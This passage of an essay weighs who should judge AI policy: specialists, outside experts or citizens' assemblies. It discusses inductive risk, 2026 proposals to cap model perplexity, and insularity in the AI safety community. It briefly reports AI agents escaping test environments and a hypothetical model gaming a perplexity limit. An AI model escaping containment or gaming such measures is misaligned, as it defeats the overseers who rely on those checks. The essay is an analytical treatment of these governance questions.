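
Collins and Evans conclude that only experts should have judged these tests, including experts from environmental and safety groups, who had good reason to look for missing rails. The same applies when an AI company demonstrates that its safeguards work. The public can see that an attack failed, but it takes a specialist from outside the company to notice that the company chose an easy attack.

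Using a product doesn't necessarily make someone an expert on it. After government scientists found that AD-X2, a battery additive, had no significant effect, industrial and individual users campaigned for it so hard that the director of the US National Bureau of Standards lost his job. He got it back after scientists protested. The users had plenty of experience with batteries but no way to separate the additive's effect from everything else that affects how long a battery lasts.

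Scientists sometimes welcome help from people without formal qualifications. When they suspected trickery in research on the paranormal, and in a French scientist's claims about homeopathy, they called in stage magicians, who know how people fake results. Collins and Evans also consider a less flattering explanation, that the magicians gave scientists a quick and well-publicised way to reject ideas they already disliked. Under either explanation, professional pride evidently didn't stop the scientists from asking outsiders for help.

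### Outside experts in US AI policy

Mittelsteadt, himself a computer scientist, makes the political case for outside experts. He thinks US officials asked technologists to answer questions from other fields. In August 2023, he counted 22 technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives among the 26 members of the National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress created to advise on AI policy. The other four had non-technical backgrounds.

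NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee* (2025), by contrast, describes the committee's members as having a "broad and interdisciplinary range" of experience, from companies, universities, non-profits and civil society. Both descriptions could be accurate, because people who work for very different employers may have similar training. The membership had also changed by then. ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Department Names New National AI Advisory Committee Members* (2024) reports that four people joined in September 2024, including the chief operating officer of a university and a former president of a foundation.

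Mittelsteadt's figure of 22 also groups executives with computer scientists, which Collins and Evans would not do. They allow that the head of a large technical project can have "referred" expertise, meaning that having contributed to a related science helps the manager understand the specialists' work. An executive who used to design chips might qualify, but one whose background is in sales would not, at least on technical questions.

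Mittelsteadt's more detailed example is the National AI Research Resource Task Force. Its job was to study a shared public store of computing power and data for AI researchers, because of concerns that high costs kept people outside the big technology companies from competing. Congress required its 12 members to be technical experts in AI or related fields. The Biden administration then added an economist and a non-technical policy expert in supporting roles.

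The task force's final report was 104 pages long, and by Mittelsteadt's count two paragraphs covered the problem that the resource was supposed to solve. The rest explained how to build and run the resource. Whether computing costs keep competitors out of a market is a question for economists. Mittelsteadt says market research suggests that in most cases these costs don't keep many out, though the task force had assumed that they did. He thinks computer scientists did what engineers do best: they designed a product.

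This account is plausible, but it's a single case, and there is another explanation. Congress had asked the task force to study how to create the resource, so economists given the same instructions might also have written mostly about it. The research on costs is also more than three years old, and the cost of training a leading model has changed a good deal since. Mittelsteadt is careful not to call the resource a bad idea, but his example does show that a task force can produce a competent technical plan without establishing that anybody needs it.

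### Who advises the US government now

These figures are now historical. The committee approved a draft report for the incoming Trump administration on 28 January 2025, according to Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). An undated version of its official page, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, lists no upcoming meetings. Elsewhere in government, NPR's *Trump cuts target federal advisory boards* (2026) reports that the administration has ended or suspended more than 100 federal advisory committees, and Riddle's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026) reports that it has dismissed hundreds of volunteer experts.

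In March 2026 President Trump named 13 people to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which advises the White House on science policy. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) found that almost all were current or former chief executives of technology companies. Only one was a university scientist. Earlier presidents had also appointed people from industry, but usually heads of research or chief technology officers. Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires* counts 7 academics among the 13 members in Trump's first term and 19 among the 28 under Biden. Three of the new chief executives do have doctorates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, two of them in nuclear engineering and plasma physics. The president could still appoint up to 11 more members.

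A newer body, which the president calls the Super Intelligence Force, deals specifically with AI. In October 2026 he chose four officials to lead it: the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the government's personnel director. According to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), it has no budget or authority in law, and its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that the vice president and the Treasury secretary are also members. The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

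Chief executives and senior officials have largely replaced computer scientists on these bodies, so the complaint that computer scientists dominate them is out of date. But Mittelsteadt wanted people who knew about labour markets, copyright or schools. The Super Intelligence Force may find such people and listen to them, but nobody can tell from its leaders' job titles whether it will.

### What older safety fields suggest

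In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, Shannon Vallor, an AI ethicist, and Ewa Luger, who studies how people interact with data, argue that technical specialists have repeatedly missed dangers that other experts would have known about. They wrote it in 2023, when the British government was recruiting AI researchers for a new task force and planned to rely heavily on technical evaluations, which test what a model can do.

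Vallor and Luger take their examples from older technologies. Car engineers designed seat belts and crash-test dummies around the average male body and assumed these designs would protect women equally well, but women died in crashes at much higher rates. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, were less accurate for patients with darker skin, and during the COVID pandemic they often failed to detect dangerously low oxygen in these patients. Vallor and Luger also ask whether anyone could design a safe laboratory for dangerous germs without knowing what mistakes people make when tired or distracted.

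The laboratory is the clearest example of a danger that technical evaluation can miss. An engineer can test whether a door seals properly, but whether staff will prop it open at the end of a double shift depends on how the laboratory is managed. Someone who studies organisations is more likely to ask about that. AI companies have a similar problem. Stan reports that the Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic and the research non-profit METR, because AI agents broke out of the environments meant to contain them during tests. Measuring how good an agent is at escaping can't establish whether the people running the test were in a hurry, or whether anyone had the job of watching.

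In their short opinion article, Vallor and Luger don't examine any accident in detail or show that a broader team would have prevented one. They also co-direct a research programme that brings these disciplines together, so they have an interest in the conclusion. The crash tests lacked technical knowledge about how different bodies respond to an impact, so the examples support adding experts from other fields. They don't show that lay citizens would have spotted the problem, although a woman whose seat belt had never fitted comfortably might well have.

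### Who decides which fields are relevant

The biggest gap in the theory is at the first step, choosing which fields are relevant to a decision. This has to be settled before anyone can ask who the experts in those fields are, but Collins and Evans admit that they have "almost nothing to say" about it. They suggest that a field counts if its knowledge is continuous with that of the specialists already involved, which would include astronomy and exclude astrology, and they accept that views about which fields are legitimate will change over time.

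Continuity is enough to exclude astrology, but it helps less with the disputes that come up in AI policy. Labour economics is not continuous with machine learning in the way that computer security plainly is, yet it is essential to the question of who will lose their jobs. Which expertise is relevant therefore depends on the question, so whoever writes the question partly chooses the experts. Congress asked for a plan for a shared computing resource and appointed engineers. If it had asked why small companies struggle to compete, it would presumably have appointed economists. Wynne and Sheila Jasanoff, another scholar of science and politics, have objected that choosing the question involves values and so can't be left to experts.

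Collins and Evans distinguish sciences whose disputes may eventually be settled in the laboratory from sciences of large systems that are too complicated to predict. Some of these systems, such as the climate, also respond to what people decide to do about them. In such cases, they count expertise in politics, regulation and sociology as part of the technical work. The effects of AI on society seem to fit this description, because the number of jobs lost or attacks carried out depends partly on laws and on how companies behave. If so, economists and lawyers are entitled to take part in the technical discussion. The internal workings of a model are closer to the laboratory kind, so an economist has no special claim to be heard on them.

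In practice, politicians decide which expertise to recognise. The order that set up the president's science council requires members with "diverse perspectives and expertise", according to AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026), but the president decides what counts as diverse. In a Scientific American article, the evolutionary biologist Vaughan Cooper complained that the new council had no biologist, and the science-policy specialist Kenny Evans said that the council's membership has historically reflected the president's priorities.

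An elected president has a better claim to set priorities than a committee of scientists. But a president who chooses which fields to consult can avoid unwelcome advice without having to reject it. Publishing the question in advance, along with the fields to be consulted and the reasons for leaving others out, would make that harder. If the question were whether to release a model that can help design viruses, a biologist could point out that the list leaves out epidemiology.

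## The case for giving ordinary citizens a say

Adding epidemiology to the list would include epidemiologists but still leave out almost everyone a new virus could infect. Most of those people know little about epidemiology or AI, and supporters of giving them a say can accept this. They can argue that people who have to live with a risk are entitled to help decide on it, and that technical judgements themselves contain value questions. Some add that large groups are good at getting facts right, an idea that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's theorem on majority votes, but whether they are depends on how well the members judge.

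### The people who bear the risk

A surgeon who thinks an operation is worth the risk still needs the patient's consent. The surgeon knows the odds better, and the patient may refuse for a poor reason, but it's the patient's body. The entitlement argument applies the same reasoning to technology. If a company releases a model that makes a cyberattack on a hospital more likely, the patients there bear some of the risk, including those who have never used the model and own no shares in the company. On this view, leaving them out of the decision wrongs them even if the release turns out well.

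Surgery differs from technology, though, because a patient can refuse an operation without stopping anyone else's, while a town can't have a nuclear power station only for the residents who agreed to it. If everyone at risk had a veto, one objector could stop almost anything. So supporters usually ask for less than individual consent. They want citizens to have a share in a collective decision that may go against them.

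The all-affected principle in political theory holds that a decision should involve everyone it affects. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin concluded that the principle, taken to its logical end, would give virtually everyone in the world a vote on virtually everything. That sounds absurd for most decisions but less so for advanced AI, because an AI system that escaped human control would affect people across national borders. It is also hard to reconcile with the view that a panel of Americans would be enough.

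When Sam Altman explained in October 2026 why OpenAI takes a looser approach to safeguards than Anthropic, he said that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits". Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, replies that nobody elected Altman to make that choice, and that the vast majority of people wouldn't make it. The essay cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to put safeguards in place. These results show that people want more caution than they are getting, but not that they reject Altman's trade-off altogether, since someone who wants safeguards first may accept a fair amount of risk afterwards.

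In a democracy, elections give citizens a say in government decisions, but companies make many of the largest decisions about AI. An election also covers AI along with taxes, wars and everything else, so nobody can tell from the result what level of AI risk the public finds acceptable.

### Value questions inside technical judgements

The entitlement argument would apply even if specialists could answer every question about a technology without making value judgements. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that they can't. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt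 buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of making such a mistake inductive risk.

A little arithmetic shows how much can depend on this. Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit B if it proves safe and a loss L if it proves harmful, and that the probability of harm is p. Counting no release as zero, the expected value of a release is:

(1 − p) × B − p × L

This is positive when p is below B / (B + L). For an official who thinks the loss would be 99 times as large as the benefit, the limit is 1%, while for one who thinks it would be 999 times as large, the limit is 0.1%.

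Suppose both officials accept the specialists' estimate that the probability of harm is 0.5%. The release then has an expected value of 0.5B for one official, who should approve it, and −4B for the other, who should refuse. More testing might end the dispute, because at 0.05% both would release the model and at 2% both would refuse. But if the estimate stays between 0.1% and 1%, improving it won't help them agree.

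The formula also does not account for who gains and who loses, because it adds everyone's gains and losses together. Two people could agree on B, L and p and still disagree about whether a company may take the benefit while hospital patients bear the risk.

In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey answered Rudner by arguing that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the 0.5% and let other people apply the limit. Rudner had anticipated this argument, and held that a scientist who states the probability has already accepted the hypothesis that it is 0.5%. That seems a bit hasty, since a scientist can give a range or say how uncertain the figure is.

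Heather Douglas made a stronger reply in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), because it concerns choices scientists make long before they have a probability to report. One of Douglas's cases is research on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Over the years, different pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver and counted different numbers of tumours. Counting the borderline slides as cancer makes needless regulation more likely, while not counting them makes it more likely that a real danger goes unregulated.

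AI testers face the same choice. Suppose they attack a model's safeguards 1,000 times, and 4 attacks clearly succeed while 8 produce an answer that might help a criminal. The success rate is 0.4% or 1.2%, depending on whether they count those eight as successes. The testers make that choice before an official sees the figure.

The testers could report both figures, which is roughly the defence Gregor Betz offers in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013). This works well for one choice, but a large evaluation involves hundreds, and no official could use a report that gave the result for every combination. So specialists probably can't remove values from their work completely. Lay citizens could help set a rule in advance, such as that doubtful cases count as failures when lives are at stake, and leave the specialists to grade the transcripts by it.

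### Whether the two parts can be kept apart

Collins and Evans can accept most of this. Their theory separates expertise from political rights, so they can leave the choice between 1% and 0.1% to the public and the estimate of 0.5% to people with relevant experience. They also admit that experts with formal qualifications tend to pronounce on public matters in secret, and that in practice this is usually the urgent problem, the opposite of the one they set out to solve. They hope that a clear limit on who counts as an expert might reassure people who fear that wider participation would let in irrationality. In a later book, *Why Democracies Need Science* (2017), they add that a government may overrule a scientific consensus but must not misrepresent it.

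In 2003, the journal that had published Collins and Evans's theory printed two replies. One of them, Brian Wynne's *Seasick on the Third Wave?*, objects that Collins and Evans treat public disputes as disputes about whether some claim is true, and assume that the experts have identified the right claim. Tests of Fable 5's safeguards, for example, couldn't settle who should be held responsible for a failure nobody had predicted.

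Sheila Jasanoff's *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* adds that institutions and political cultures shape what counts as relevant expertise, so nobody can identify the relevant experts independently of politics. Jasanoff also argues that besides adding missing knowledge, laypeople can question assumptions that powerful institutions have stopped noticing.

Both replies are convincing about who should choose the question, but they are weaker objections to the separation once someone has chosen it. If the question is how often attackers get past a safeguard, the answer is the same whether a minister or a nurse asked it. This suggests that citizens should help write the question, specialists should answer it, and citizens or their representatives should then decide what to do. The order can't be rigid, because an answer sometimes shows that the question was wrong. Testers who look for hacking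 and find fraud, for example, need a way to ask what else people want them to look for.

### The 2026 proposals to limit AI

In late 2026, leading AI companies asked how far AI should go. In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring (making AI do what people intend, and checking that it does) "to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Pachocki is well placed to judge what monitoring can detect, but that expertise doesn't make him right about how good alignment and monitoring must be to count as "sufficient."

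*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(probability) over the pieces that actually came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely pieces, so lower perplexity means a better model.

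Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if they didn't. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is a bit harsh, because the post does tie the first limit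 to whether people can still monitor what models do. But without a specific limit and someone to check compliance, a company could always declare its own safeguards adequate.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, picks out two problems from Anthropic's article. Companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment challenges, and they could use the intervening time to find better ways to train models. Lorica also notes that two OpenAI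 models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

Companies might also game the measure, perhaps very easily. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that assigns zero probability to any text containing the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, so by this measure it looks like the weakest model in the world. They expect auditors to catch this trick but worry about subtler ones. They also share the worry about better training methods, because a company that kept finding them while the limit held could advance rapidly once it ended or somebody broke it. Even so, they would support the limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance, preferably alongside other restrictions.

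Most of these objections are for specialists to settle. A member of the public can follow the example of the letter Z in a minute, but couldn't find a subtler trick in the training data. Other parts of the proposal are a mixture:

| Question | Technical part | Value part |
|---|---|---|
| How fast is loss falling? | All of it | None |
| Would a limit on loss slow AI down if companies turned to reinforcement learning? | All of it | None |
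| Has a company gamed the measure? | What auditors find in its data and code | How much doubt to allow before penalising it |
| Can people still monitor what models do? | How much misbehaviour the monitors miss | How much is too much |
| Would rivals keep to the limit? | How well inspectors could detect cheating | How much risk of falling behind to accept |
| How far should AI exceed people? | What AI of a given ability could do | Whether people want to live with it |

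Even the top row involves a value judgment. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then. That is a factual finding, and laypeople have no reason to vote on it. But OpenAI measured its models on text from its own computer code. A limit based on that text would presumably track programming skill better than persuasion, and loss curves can't show which ability people should worry about more.

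OpenAI's leaders apparently agree about the bottom row. Constantin reports that their post leaves it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Altman, Brockman and their co-founder Ilya Sutskever had already written that the limits and goals of such systems should be set democratically, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. Somebody would have to organise the decision in either case.

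### Landemore's assembly

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, has proposed a way to give ordinary citizens a say. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), an essay she wrote with Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, argues that the heads of AI companies can't simply agree to slow down, because each company fears its rivals and the American and Chinese governments fear each other.

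The essay compares competing companies and countries to hunters after a stag. They can catch it only if everyone holds their position, but any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a poorer but certain meal. All of them prefer the stag, so each will stay as long as they trust the others to stay. In the same way, a shared slowdown would be worth more to each company and country than a temporary lead, but they race because they expect the others to race. They therefore need someone all sides trust to verify that rivals are keeping to the pace. Outside evaluators whom the companies engage, and who use the companies' own risk thresholds, can't reassure a competitor, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang would have a citizens' assembly set the pace. Its members would be chosen by lot, hear evidence and deliberate. The assembly would reflect the diversity of humanity and be independent of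 both companies and governments.

The comparison holds only if the players prefer a shared slowdown to winning. Reassurance wouldn't sway a government that would rather win. The assembly's independence would also be hard to guarantee, since each member would go home to a country whose government might dislike the result. An assembly couldn't inspect a data centre, so specialists would still have to do the verification. It would probably contribute a threshold that none of the competitors wrote, which the companies can't offer one another.

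Because a global assembly would take years, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes a three-tier process that starts with something quicker. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask people across the world what they want AI to do and never do, which could produce draft principles within months. An online deliberation would then let people argue with each other and correct the draft. Local and national assemblies would follow, and a global one would ratify, change or replace the result. Landemore admits that chatbot users may not represent humanity. The models that summarised their answers might also distort them, since a study of 25 leading models found that the models' values were often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries used for comparison.

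Another problem with consultations run by companies is that the company chooses the questions, decides which recommendations are feasible, and can leave out whatever threatens its business, as Cohen and Suzor (2024) describe in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*. Majority opinion can also miss a threat that falls mainly on a minority. Cohen and Suzor don't reject consultation, but they also want people to be able to challenge a company's decisions, which requires ways to organise, information that doesn't come from the company, and some separation of powers over the company. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* is more sceptical of temporary panels and argues for paying attention to lasting democratic publics instead. The entitlement argument doesn't settle which of these is best, since a vote, a seat on a panel and a right to sue would each give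 people some part in the decision.

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* separates four tasks. Assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secret information. In an emergency, officials would have to act at once, but within limits that an assembly had helped to set. When an AI agent escaped from its test environment and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, there was no time to convene an assembly, but one could have said months earlier what kind of escape should lead to a pause, and for how long.

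### Brennan on competence

The political philosopher Jason Brennan thinks supporters of the entitlement argument have the wrong entitlement in mind. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), he asks readers to imagine a jury that ignores the evidence, or doesn't understand it, and convicts the defendant. The defendant has a serious complaint, even if the jurors were a fair sample of the public. Brennan concludes that people have a right to competent, good-faith decisions from anyone who holds that kind of power over them. A bad decision about a dangerous model could kill more people than a bad verdict. On this view, the hospital patients are owed a competent decision, whoever makes it.

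Defenders of democracy often answer with a line from David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008): "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon's knowledge doesn't give the surgeon a right to operate. But Brennan can agree with that, because ruling out incompetent decision-makers is different from putting the best-informed person in charge.

A better democratic reply is that specialists' competence covers only part of the decision. They can be much better than other people at estimating the 0.5%, but no exam could show that someone who puts the loss at 99 times the benefit is more competent than someone who puts it at 999 times. A rule that only the competent may decide therefore doesn't favour specialists when it comes to weighing the loss against the benefit. Brennan's own example, the jury, also supports the case for citizen participation. Jurors are lay citizens chosen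 by lot, and courts try to make them competent by narrowing the question, keeping out misleading evidence and having a judge explain the law. A citizens' assembly could work in a similar way. Its members would have a better reason to learn than voters do, since one voice in a hundred counts for much more than one vote in millions.

Brennan's objection still has some force, because views about values often rest on beliefs about facts. Someone may put the loss at 999 times the benefit only because they think a single attack would shut down the electricity grid for years. If engineers expect the power back within days, that person has made a factual mistake. Specialists are entitled to say so, and a panel that ignored them would be like Brennan's jury.

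### Is AI too hard for the public to judge?

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 17 of them Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence statement called "We Must Act Now". They called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI so that it benefits society. Landemore objects that society appears in the statement only as a beneficiary. Leaving the public out of the call to act doesn't prove that the signatories think it incapable. They may just have named the people who can act soonest, and many policymakers are elected.

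Many people, including many members of the public, think AI is so much harder than other technologies that ordinary citizens can't form a useful opinion on it. Critics call this attitude "AI exceptionalism". They argue that a voter can have a reasonable view on nuclear power without being able to build a reactor, and that most questions about AI policy likewise require only a working grasp of the main ideas and trade-offs, which people can acquire without learning to build a model. For example, an engineer who designs hiring software may have to choose between treating equally qualified applicants alike and selecting the same share of applicants from each group. People can judge which rule is fairer without the training needed to write either one as a formula.

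The critics seem right about value questions like this one. On technical questions, AI is unusually hard to judge because it changes quickly, its developers can't fully explain how their models work, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count. But specialists face these difficulties too, so they are a weak reason for leaving the whole decision to specialists.

Speed is the more serious difficulty for a citizens' panel. At the rates Cotra and Denain report, OpenAI's models now improve as much on this measure in under two months as they used to in a year. A panel that spent six months considering whether to release a particular model would finish long after the company had replaced it. But the panel's view of how much risk is acceptable, and who should bear it, would go out of date much more slowly.

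## Whether informed outsiders are shut out of AI safety and governance

Lawyers, economists and experienced volunteers could tell policymakers what they know about AI without waiting for someone to convene them, as a citizens' panel must. If little of that knowledge reaches policymakers, either these outsiders have little to add or something keeps them out. Critics of the AI safety community think outsiders are kept out, and quite a few of the community's members agree.

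### What observers and members report

In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, and four colleagues published a study of the AI safety community's web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They concluded that the activities that hold the community together also produce its knowledge. For example, a student might join a campus group, read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, find a job through a careers site linked to effective altruism and start posting research on the forums. By then the student knows the vocabulary and many of the people who will judge the research. A labour economist of the same age would not know the vocabulary or the people, even though nobody had turned the economist away.

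*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports close-knit networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation, with a risk of "epistemic monoculture" (everyone reasoning from the same assumptions). In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that most members came from a few disciplines: computer science and engineering, statistics, mathematics, physics and some philosophy.

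Ahmed's team studied one community and had no comparison group, so their work can't show that AI safety is more closed than, say, macroeconomics. They began in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed. People who share a funder are more likely than most to know each other, so that starting point may have made the community look more close-knit than it was. Ahmed is also a critic of the field. She told the podcast that its members had created a "self aggrandizing hero narrative", although she found most of the people she interviewed "very earnest".

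*Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked what mistakes their own community had made, nine named too much abstract theory and eight named insularity. Of those eight, two thought colleagues had been too quick to dismiss AI ethics researchers, two wanted more contact with universities, and two complained about jargon such as "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

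Another two said that the computer scientists and mathematicians in the field undervalued other disciplines. One of them, Gillian Hadfield, said that many AI safety researchers talk about "human values" as if there were a list of norms on which everyone agrees, while social scientists think norms arise from how people interact and keep changing. She mentioned signs telling people to wear a mask, which stayed up long after everyone knew that the rule no longer applied. An AI system that had learned only the written rules would treat the mask rule as still in force. If she is right, engineers were missing something that a sociologist could easily have told them.

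Holly Elmore, who founded the US branch of the campaign group PauseAI, suspected that the rationalists (the circle around the LessWrong forum) were deliberately insular and wanted to work only with people who shared their views. She also recalled members complaining that too many stupid or irrational newcomers were joining.

At least eight of the 17 interviewees thought insularity worth mentioning. The interviewer didn't raise every theme with everyone, so the other nine may have agreed. The interviewees also weren't a representative sample. The interviewer picked them partly for seniority and partly because they were easy to reach, and all of them already took existential risk from AI seriously. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available, though several interviewees criticised it. A bigger gap is that the interviews didn't include anyone the field had turned away.

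### Who gets in, and who pays

Transformer quotes Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, as saying it was "so much easier" to take on somebody he already knew, because a stranger has to be vetted from scratch. Membership of the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, depends on winning "significant trust" from existing members. The forum's suggested way to win it is to post a lot of very good work on LessWrong, and its moderators say that working on alignment for a living isn't enough.

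The same people also often hold several roles. METR, which tests advanced models, grew out of a non-profit whose founder had worked at OpenAI. When Transformer reported on the field, that founder was head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre and was married to a senior adviser at the funder Coefficient Giving. Many researchers in the San Francisco area have close friends or partners in the same office or at an AI company. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled these conflicts in good faith. Still, criticising a popular research programme may also mean criticising a friend's work and a funder's judgement.

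Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, which would normally give a journalist reason to avoid criticizing the field, so the criticism is somewhat more believable. However, nearly everyone the article quotes works in AI research. It gives good examples of how insiders choose people but doesn't count the people they passed over.

The harm from excluding outsiders is easier to see than the number of people excluded. Researchers in natural language processing, an older academic field that studies how computers handle text, have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability (the study of what a model's internal parts do) reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic venues. Other researchers compared work on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with ape-language research from 50 years ago. They fear that a small,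 close-knit group of believers could again read too much into what it sees. Anyone who knew the history of the ape studies could have raised that problem, even if they couldn't train a model.

### Safety and ethics researchers

Many of the best-informed outsiders to AI safety are people who work on AI ethics. They mostly study harms that AI already causes, such as biased hiring software and wrongful arrests after face-recognition errors, while safety researchers focus on what more capable systems might do.

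Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They started with about 102,000 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They labelled each author by the mix of keywords in the author's papers and looked at who had written with whom. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and just 5% of papers provided more than 85% of the connections between the two. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within one field rose to 90.7%, so contact between the fields depends on a fairly small number of people.

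These numbers may understate how much the fields overlap. Roytburg and Miller classed 51% of authors with at least two papers as mixed, because their work contained keywords from both fields. Specialists in any subject also tend to write with each other, which doesn't mean they shut others out. The analysis leaves out forum posts and preprints, where much AI safety work appears, so it probably misses some of the most insular work and some of the most open.

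The two groups also share more concerns than their quarrels suggest. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers and found that both groups worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. They report that some people try to discredit the other side, for instance by accusing the founders of AI safety of bad intentions or by dismissing ethics work as "non-technical". Others avoid the disagreement, or attend the same conference but sit in different rooms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would prefer the two sides to work on shared problems while being open about their remaining disagreements.

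Part of the disagreement is about what "safe" means. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) compared a 2022 White House document, which covered discrimination and other everyday harms, with a California bill on mass casualties and severe financial damage. A model could satisfy either one and fail the other. At the British AI safety summit in 2023, Kamala Harris, then US vice president, asked whether it isn't existential for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes. Anyone who accepts Harris's point will think that a domestic violence lawyer has relevant expertise, but people who reserve "existential" for threats to humanity may not think to invite one.

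### Academics who dismissed AI safety

For years, though, the AI safety community was itself an outsider. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote it off as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of models at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone who is "trying to recruit you to their religion". Krueger has also written that some established researchers placed LessWrong's users on "mount stupid", where people know very little but are very confident.

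Some of that suspicion was reasonable. LessWrong has hosted confident claims with little support, and experts in any field are used to outsiders who think they have overturned it. But academics who dismissed AI safety because of who was writing about it, without looking at the arguments, were late to a subject that many academics now take seriously. Saphra calls it a "super, super hot topic" among students.

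The AI safety community reacted by building its own forums, training programmes and funding. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues, some said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Others said they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. The safety community and the wider machine learning field then had less reason to read each other's work, and newcomers had to choose whose standards to meet.

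### How deference silences people who know something

People can also keep useful knowledge to themselves even when the group would be glad to hear it. Suppose a group has to choose between two answers, only one of which is right. Each person has a private hint that is right 70% of the time, and they take turns giving an answer without revealing their hint.

The first speaker follows their own hint. If the second speaker's hint agrees, they give the same answer. If it disagrees, the two hints cancel out, and the second speaker may as well go with their own. The third speaker can therefore work out both hints:

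| Hints of the first two speakers | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% | Everyone after them gives the right answer |
| Both wrong | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% | Everyone after them gives the wrong answer |
| One right, one wrong | 42% | The third speaker starts afresh |

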